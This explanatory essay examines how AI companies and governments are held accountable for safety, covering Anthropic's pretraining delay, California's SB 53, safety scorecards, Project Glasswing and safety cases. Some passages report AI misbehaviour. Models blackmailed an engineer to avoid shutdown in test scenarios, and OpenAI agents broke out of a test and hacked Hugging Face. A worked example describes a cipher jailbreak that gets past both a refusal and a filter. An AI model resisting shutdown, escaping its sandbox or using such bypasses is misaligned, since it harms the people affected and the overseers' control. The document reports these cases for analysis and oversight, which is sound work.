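On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay followed up his September call for a slowdown. According to the main passage, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of building a model) "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted the decision.

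The delay is an output that anyone with access could easily verify. A large training run uses a lot of hardware and leaves records, so an auditor could confirm that it did not begin before January. Confirming that Anthropic had planned to begin in November would require internal documents from before the decision. Without them, a company could announce a delay to a run that was never going to start on time.

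The delay's effect on the world is much harder to establish. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that when a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It is far smaller than six weeks because the delay did not stop Anthropic's other research. It is also a counterfactual from a model, so nobody can ever check it against what happened.

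Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is roughly the time Anthropic gave up, whereas the forecasters estimated how much time the world gained, which they put at two or three days.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues generally that AI companies must "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but the main stated purpose of this delay was to improve security and alignment, not to postpone dangerous capabilities. By that standard, the delay succeeds if the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November and the next model behaves better than it otherwise would have. Hiring the same outside team to attempt a break-in before and after the delay could test the first condition. The second is harder to test because nobody will train the model that Anthropic would have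 built in November.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training. If Anthropic published that standard, outsiders would have a better way to hold it accountable than a date, because a company can keep a promise to wait six weeks without fixing anything.

The essay contained a second promise that sounds smaller. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but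 this is not independent support because it also uses the AI Futures Project's model. Still, a two-week wait seems to delay progress more than a six-week one because it applies again with every new model, which suggests that the size of an output can be a poor guide to its effect.

Keeping the 14-day promise involves more judgement than keeping to a start date. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research aims at capabilities, and it can end the wait, which it adopted "as an experiment". The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the wait is far too little. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Adler had objected to earlier slowdowns for a different reason, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable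 pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### When the law enforces a company's own rules

California first considered holding AI companies accountable for something closer to outcomes. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and let the state's attorney general sue when they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, then wrote SB 53. According to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he rebuilt SB 53 around disclosure in July 2025 on the advice of a group of experts Newsom had convened. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it further.

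New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature passed a version that barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments replaced that ban with basically the same duties that California places on large developers. The American Enterprise Institute defends this approach, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

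| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act with code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Follow a framework and give it to the regulator |
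| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own promise now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked embarrassment. A developer must also publish a safety report by the time it releases a new frontier model, which addresses the late reports of 2025. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. It can still change the framework before explaining why, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it.

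The $1 million penalty is small for the companies concerned. The framework duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the penalty is less than 0.2 percent of what any of them earns in a year. Ziosi presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy, which makes the low penalty less of a defect. But the penalty would have little effect on a company's decision about whether to delay a valuable release.

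#### The complaint about OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as having a high capability for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model at that level, such as deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

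OpenAI replied that it required those safeguards only when a model had both a high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it did not think the model had the latter. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but was confident that it had complied with the law. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a penalty over the complaint, or any other penalty under the law's framework provisions.

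The dispute was over the meaning of a document that the accused company had written and could rewrite. Courts usually read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody has yet tested whether courts would read a safety framework the same way. If they didn't, a company could make a strict-sounding promise and then choose the lenient reading once it mattered.

#### The European code

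The EU's code of practice leaves companies less room to judge themselves. Companies that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company sets in advance the level of risk it will accept and goes ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. This resembles the Seoul promise, except that the company must send its framework and its reasoning on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which can ask for more information or run its own evaluation of the model.

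The public sees less than in California, because companies have to publish only summaries of their framework and model reports, and only where this is needed to deal with the risk. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest fine would be about $300 million, or 300 times California's penalty for a single violation. The Commission has been able to impose such fines for only four months and does not appear to have fined a developer over its safety framework.

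#### What the framework laws leave out

Requiring a company to follow its own rules does not cover harm that those rules failed to prevent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the incident too minor for SB 53's reporting rules. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack.

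Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less in them. If a company wrote "we will not release the model until outside testers have failed to break its filters for 30 days" and then released it on day 20, the attorney general would have an easy case. The company could avoid most of that risk by writing "we will apply appropriate safeguards" instead. Ziosi lists how detailed frameworks should be among the choices that California still has to make. If the state accepts wording that vague, its lawyers will rarely be able to show that a company has broken its promise.

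## How companies and governments are scored on their promises

Outsiders often rely on scorecards to judge whether an AI company keeps its safety promises. Three of the most detailed scorecards measure different things. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised the US government in 2023 and 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the companies' safety frameworks as documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades safety practices more generally in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

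| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they score | Public evidence that a company kept its White House commitments | The content and wording of a company's framework | Practices, policies, test scores and incidents |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Items | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators with no fixed weights |
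| Evidence | Companies' own public documents to the end of 2024 | The frameworks alone | Public sources and a survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

OpenAI got 83 percent on the first scorecard and 33 percent on the second. These scores don't conflict, because the first measures whether OpenAI could show that it had kept one set of promises, and the second measures how strong a different set is. Neither estimates how much harm the company's models do.

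### Scoring what companies disclose

The White House commitments came with no test of whether a company had kept them, so Wang and colleagues created one. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

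Almost all the indicators describe activities or outputs. They cover whether a company attacks its own models to find flaws, belongs to an information-sharing forum, pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, publishes its models' limitations and supports training for workers. No indicator measures whether anyone has stolen a company's models, although one covers whether it has a programme to detect insiders who might.

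A company that keeps a commitment but publishes no evidence of it gets the same score as one that does nothing. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Some of the eleven may have poor security, while others may protect their weights well without describing how. The rest mostly don't develop models, so the commitment hardly applied to them.

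The 17 percent average also depends on which of two scores is used for Palantir, which sells data analysis software. The company gets zero for weight security in the paper's text but full marks in its table of scores. Using full marks raises the average to 23 percent, the figure in the paper's results section. The overall average also differs slightly between versions. It is 53 percent in the version of the paper cited here and 52 percent in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.

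A weak effort can score the same as a strong one, because each indicator is worth one point or none. All sixteen companies got a point for having a forum on safety standards, since all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, though its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this and gave credit for constructive steps even where a company also did something that worked against the same goal. They were a little stricter about attacks on models, where a separate indicator required testing to cover every kind of risk named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got that point.

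Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received all four points for the commitment on marking AI-made audio and images, one for each indicator. Those points are worth 13 percentage points of the total and help explain why this commitment had the highest average of the eight, at 92 percent.

The easiest way for a company to raise its score is to publish more. Anthropic got the point for an insider-threat programme because its published policy indicated that one existed. Another company with such a programme could gain 3.3 percentage points by publishing a similar sentence, without making its model weights any more secure. Publishing the sentence would still improve transparency, since outsiders could then ask about the programme.

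Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence because the companies made their promises publicly, supported transparency in general, and control what they publish and therefore their own scores. They accept that security is a special case, where too much detail would help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without giving away anything important. They concede that yes-or-no scoring leaves out useful information, but argue that it makes the judgements less subjective.

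This is a good defence of the scorecard as a measure of what the public can find out, but a weaker one of using the scores to rank companies' conduct. It supports their main recommendation, that companies should have to report how they met each commitment in a form that others can check. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The members may take safety more seriously, but they are also large AI developers that publish many documents, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributes to the gap.

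### Scoring how a promise is worded

Stelling and colleagues tried to avoid that bias by reading only the safety frameworks, partly because companies differ in how many other documents they publish. They work or worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. They took their 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 to 100 percent. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider".

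The median score was 18 percent. Most companies named no executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve got zero for involving internal auditors. None scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it was willing to accept. The criteria are deliberately demanding, and the researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so the field's youth doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

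The scorecard measures companies' promises rather than their conduct. A company scores well for having a threshold even if its models would become dangerous long before crossing it. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor who knows little about AI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

A company's safety framework can differ widely from what the company does. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published the month after the model's release, left them out. Anyone who read only the final version would not know that Grok 4 had exceeded a limit xAI once proposed.

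A lawyer could raise a company's score in a few days by copying the strictest clauses from rivals' frameworks, but risk would fall only if the company then followed them. The researchers write that going from 18 to 54 percent "could represent a substantial safety improvement" if better frameworks are associated with lower risk. They couldn't test that assumption because their data contain no measure of risk.

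The framework from G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24 percent, ahead of Google DeepMind's with 20 percent. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write it. That advice may have raised the score by improving the framework, by showing G42 what the people who set the criteria were looking for, or both.

Rankings also depend on what a scorecard counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's had more phrases that left decisions open. The project AI Lab Watch, which also counted research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

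The researchers defend scoring documents by arguing that a framework exists partly so that outsiders can hold a company to it, and that a company with good private practices should write them down. Scoring the same criteria each time also lets outsiders see when a company quietly weakens a promise. Public scores give companies some reason to be specific, whereas California's fines give them a reason to be vague. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether customers, employees and investors pay attention to the scores.

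### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is broader than the other two. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, grade each company in the areas they know. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grades, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did well at preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

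One of the six areas, Current Harms, is described as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of its nine indicators are scores on published safety tests, which measure the quality of a product. Three others cover safeguards against tampering, marks on AI-made content, and users' privacy. The remaining two are new, and cover military uses of a company's models and the company's record of publicly reported safety incidents, including its response to them. The incident record comes closest to an outcome, though it includes only harms that became public.

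The Future of Life Institute recognises this problem. It quotes a reviewer who called the area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm" and lists some missing harms, including suicides and damage to the environment and to people's ability to think for themselves. It says many of these harms are hard to measure, attribute or compare between companies, so it recommends treating the test scores as a floor. It intends to cover more kinds of harm in later editions.

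Some of the other indicators take very little effort to satisfy. One is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, which five of the nine companies did. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Signing the statement would commit a company to a position but would not change its next model. On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute lists ways companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, fit that description, but others, such as building a substantial safety team or restoring a promise to pause development, would demand a great deal from a company.

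The grading method makes it hard for a company to work out which easy improvement would raise its grade. Each expert decides how much each indicator matters, so answering the survey might not improve a company's grade from a reviewer who cares mainly about dangerous abilities. The method has some of the advantage of the unpredictable inspections that Bevan and Hood recommended for hospitals. But each expert's grades are confidential, so if a company drops from a C+ to a C, neither the company nor anyone else can find out exactly why.

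Most of the evidence still comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that their official reports are true and admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It left out investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. That choice is defensible, but it means that a company can have terrible security without losing marks. Wang and colleagues gave companies zero for not disclosing this investment, which is also defensible but can lower the score of a company that keeps its excellent security secret.

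### Training to the test

Another weakness of basing grades on published safety tests is that a company can train a model on similar questions. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examines the effects of such training using a test that puts models into fictional ethical dilemmas. In earlier versions of these experiments, models from several companies sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

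Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a task much less like the test, cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants the model to behave, and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

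An outsider who saw only the test score would have counted the direct training as a success. The company could tell that it wasn't, because it also had an audit that it had not trained the model to do well on. This resembles Courty and Marschke's test for gaming, with the audit in place of the true goal. The audit is an imperfect substitute because it is also a test. The researchers also ran these experiments on older models.

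Nobody has shown that a company trained its models to do well on the tests in the Future of Life Institute's index. Models could still be trained on the tests by accident, because published questions can end up in the text that companies use for training. A scorer could reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly, but it would have to pay for new questions every year, and companies would have to trust questions they couldn't inspect.

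### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on Project Glasswing, where the difference between output and effect is easy to see. The project, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses its Claude models to find security flaws in important software. Much of that software is open source, so anyone can read and reuse the code, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) uses a public dashboard to track what happens to the flaws.

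| Stage | Number by 2 November 2026 | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 | Activity |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 | Activity |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Output |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 | Intermediate outcome |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 | Intermediate outcome |
| Patches that users installed | Unknown | Intermediate outcome |
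| Break-ins prevented | Unknown | Outcome |

By this count, maintainers have fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted far fewer fixes in the dashboard's ledger, which lists each finding separately. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, a fix rate of a little over 4 percent.

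KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, compared the two counts, 629 and 217, and found that both use Anthropic's data. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The 217 includes only findings whose status in the ledger is "fixed".

The trend in fixes depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched in September, and that figure has since risen by 208 to 629. The claim that fixes have stalled therefore depends on counting them by the ledger's status column. VulnCheck sells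 data on security flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures are accurate for what they count.

Both counts of fixes are tiny compared with the number of findings, which is the figure that makes the project sound most impressive. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check what the models find. Many findings have had no human review, and some confirmed flaws are still unreported. Fixing a flaw also takes time, so more of the reported ones will probably get patches.

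A report can also do harm, because a maintainer has to spend time on it even if it is wrong. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports, almost two thirds, went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to see everything. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to Poireault, he had analysed 34 reports from Anthropic, of which 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. KIberblick reports that curl's maintainers now accept reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of the "avalanche" they receive from all sources.

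The 94 percent is also generous because it includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of its findings. Garrity calculated that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

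Anthropic is fairly open about these limits. It calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to the project's effect than the number of confirmed flaws, and warns that a released patch may not have reached many users. In November it lowered three of its totals after finding that it had counted many flaws twice. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it can reveal the details, so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't changed them. These are good ways to make an output count trustworthy, but they don't make it evidence of an effect.

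The best available evidence on real attacks is hard to interpret. VulnCheck has tracked 442 publicly registered flaws whose discovery it credits to Anthropic, and knows of attackers using two of them. That number could be low because most of the flaws were never much use to attackers, in which case finding them prevented little, or because maintainers fixed them before anyone could exploit them, in which case the project worked. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an estimate of how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

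### How governments count their own work

Governments tend to report on AI safety much as companies do, by listing what they have done. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines, such as writing guidelines for testing models, appointing officials in charge of AI and proposing rules. A year later the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than one hundred tasks due by then. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

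The guidelines outlasted the order, and Wang and colleagues note that revoking it didn't cancel the promises companies had made to the White House. The Commerce Department, however, had only proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report regularly on their safety tests. The proposal was a completed output, but whether it led to any reports depended on the next government.

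Counting tasks let the president see whether agencies were following instructions, and the deadlines seem to have produced a lot of work in a short time. Fifteen months was also too short to expect a measurable fall in harm from AI. But nobody had set out beforehand what the hundred tasks should change in the world, so the order would have been hard to judge even if it had lasted longer.

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores governments on the promises they make at summits of the G7, a group of rich democracies. After each summit, it chooses some of the leaders' commitments and checks what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act. The Research Group averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent.

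Suppose the leaders promise to promote safe AI, and the group scores the seven countries and the European Union. If five comply fully, two comply partly and one does nothing, the average is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, which converts to 75 percent. If all eight comply partly, the average is 0, which converts to 50 percent. Full compliance requires action, not success, so neither figure measures how much safer AI became. A government could also raise its score by promising only what it already planned to do. The scoring is still useful because very few people would otherwise check whether a summit's promises were kept.

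Even the specialist institutes in the UK and US mainly report inputs, activities and outputs rather than effects. In a review of its own year, the UK's AI Security Institute lists a research partnership with Google DeepMind, closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements with the government, and the growth of its staff. Its US counterpart, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, presents its work mainly as agreements, model tests and guidance.

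Companies and governments can both claim credit for the same agreement. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing information with the government because each had signed an agreement with the US institute, and the institute could report those agreements as its own achievements. The agreements did give the institute access to the companies' models, which was a real gain. But the companies would have earned the same point, and the institute could have reported the same achievements, if its testers had found nothing or had found a serious flaw that the company ignored.

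The UK's AI Security Institute does measure more than its own activities. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models do at tasks such as copying themselves to other computers, and how they compare with PhD-level experts at planning laboratory work in chemistry and biology. These figures help a government judge how quickly some dangers may be growing, but they do not measure the institute's performance. Models would probably have become better at biology whether or not the institute existed, so it would be unfair to mark it down for their progress.

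The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists coordination between security agencies, research funding, flexible regulation and work with other countries, then claims that together these activities "ensure" that the UK can unlock AI's benefits. They may well help, but listing activities doesn't show that they achieve this outcome.

An institute could report an intermediate outcome, such as how many serious flaws it found before a model's release and how many of those the company fixed. The institute could reasonably take some of the credit for that outcome. But the institutes depend largely on companies giving them access voluntarily. A company that expected its unfixed flaws to appear in a public table might give the testers less access, and the country would then learn less about the company's models.

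### Who answers to a legislature

In Britain, the AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister answers to Parliament for its work. Committees of MPs can question that minister in public, and the department's most senior official must account to one of those committees for the department's spending. Under Bovens's test of accountability, it is therefore clear who must explain and to whom, but not what they must answer for, since the government does not appear to have given Parliament any target for the harm AI does.

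Without such a target, a minister can truthfully report that the institute is busy, whatever happens in the world. New Zealand's ministers were in a similar position when the law made them responsible for outcomes but did not require them to report any. A British minister would also have a fair excuse for not volunteering a target, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and the minister has very little control over what those companies do.

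The US Congress has a stronger tool on paper, a 1993 law that requires federal agencies to set goals, including goals for outcomes, and to report to Congress each year on how far they have met them. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a small part of the Commerce Department, and its effect on safety can easily go unnoticed among the department's many other goals. Congress can summon the commerce secretary and cut the budget, but it can't tell whether the Center has failed without some idea of what the Center was supposed to achieve.

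In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 13 of the requirements in Biden's executive order about managing AI and hiring people to work on it. It found that agencies had carried out all 13. Because this finding was independent, it is better evidence than the White House's announcement, but it also measured whether agencies had done their tasks. Biden left office four months later, and his successor, who revoked the order, had no reason to answer to Congress for whether it would have worked.

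## Arguments and outside reviews that connect outputs to outcomes

A list of completed tasks would be more useful if the people who completed them also had to explain why the tasks should make anyone safer. Engineers in several dangerous industries already do this in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong on its specific platform and why its precautions are good enough.

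*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that the developers of the most advanced models should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. *Safety Cases*, written by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that safety cases could support the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to keep risks below a threshold but did not settle how they would show they had done so. A company would then be accountable for its reasoning, which it controls, but that reasoning would have to address harm.

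### The parts of a safety case

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments, and safety cases for AI usually rely on one or more of them. The inability argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. The control argument is that the model might be able to, but safeguards would prevent the harm. The alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try. Inability arguments are the simplest to test, but they stop working as models become more capable.

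Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help somebody make a weapon. It can't argue inability, so it argues control:

| Part | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the company asks others to believe | An untrained person who keeps trying has less than a 5 percent chance of getting useful help with a weapon |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | An attack must get past both the model's own refusal and a separate filter, and the company bans an account after at most 100 attacks |
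| Evidence | Gives the facts | Of 10,000 test attacks, 200 got past the refusal and 100 got past the filter |
| Assumptions | Lists what must be true but remains untested | The two barriers fail independently, and real attacks resemble the test attacks |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Says in advance what would end the claim | Someone shows that more than one attack in 2,000 gets past both barriers |

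The testers tried the attacks on the model with the filter switched off, and then ran the same attacks through the filter alone. The refusal failed 2 percent of the time and the filter 1 percent. If the barriers fail independently, an attack gets past both with a probability of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 percent

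which is comfortably below the 5 percent in the claim.

Three weeks after release, an outside researcher reports that writing a request in a simple cipher defeats both barriers. The company goes back to its test records and finds that all 100 attacks that fooled the filter were among the 200 that fooled the model. It had built the filter from a smaller copy of the same model, so the two had the same blind spots. An attack therefore gets past both barriers one time in 100, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks is

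1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

The company has to withdraw its claim. If the release depended on that claim, the company also has to stop the model from answering such questions until there is a new case. It could build a different kind of filter and test the two barriers together. Testing them together would have exposed the problem the first time.

Both of the original test results are still correct, and as far as anyone knows, no one has been harmed. A company that answered only for its published tests, or only for known harm, would have nothing to explain. With a safety case, it must answer for the false assumption that connected the two. To cover the outcome itself, the safety case would also have to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, and how many of them would succeed with the model's help.

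*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. The new rating was still "low", but the old one had assumed a safeguard that was partly missing.

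### Asking afterwards whether the work helped

Evaluators of public programmes use a related method, contribution analysis, to judge work already done. John Mayne, an official at Canada's national audit office, developed it around 2000 for programmes where experiments were not possible. Evaluators assess whether a programme plausibly helped to cause a result, which is easier than working out how much of the result it caused. They write out the steps by which the programme was supposed to work, then check whether the steps make sense, whether staff carried them out, and whether the expected changes followed. They also have to examine other likely causes.

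New Zealand's campaign against rheumatic fever would suit this method. Officials expected that joining health and housing records would help them find children in overcrowded homes, that the families would move, and that fewer of the children would fall ill. An evaluator would check whether the families moved, whether cases fell mostly among them, and whether the earlier screening or chance could explain the fall. If the evidence supported this account, officials could fairly say that the housing moves helped, without saying how many cases they prevented.

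A contribution analysis can easily be plausible but wrong. A comparison with similar families found that Britain's Troubled Families programme had no consistent effect. Without that comparison, an evaluator might well have concluded that the programme had contributed, because its steps were sensible, councils carried them out, and most of the families improved. Contribution analysis is only as good as the evaluator's effort to test rival explanations, and people evaluating their own programme have little reason to make that effort.

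A safety case sets out the same kind of chain before the event. Contribution analysis can't replace it for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because there is no result to explain, but the two methods could be used together on smaller events. For example, a company whose safety case relies on a new filter could check a year later whether successful attacks had fallen and whether the filter was the likely reason.

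### A safety case that nobody read properly

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Designers had put that pipe close to the fuel tanks decades earlier, so the danger had existed for most of the Nimrod's life.

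The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence team managed the project, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and the hot pipe was among them. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the company's reports carefully. It later classified the fire risk from the pipe as tolerable. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

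Haddon-Cave thought all three organisations had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they were documenting a conclusion they had already reached. The work turned into form-filling, much like the checklists of New Zealand's managers. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had shifted people's attention from airworthiness to business targets.

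He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove safety. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk, and written by the people who ran the system, not consultants. He also recommended an independent regulator for military airworthiness, which the government set up in 2010.

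The Nimrod Review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail completely while appearing to be in order. It can't show how often that happens, because public inquiries are held only after accidents. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson found little evidence either way on whether safety cases work. She worried that people arguing that a system is safe will notice mainly the evidence that agrees with them, and suggested that they try to show that it is unsafe. An AI company could follow this advice by paying a second team to write the opposing case.

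### What OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

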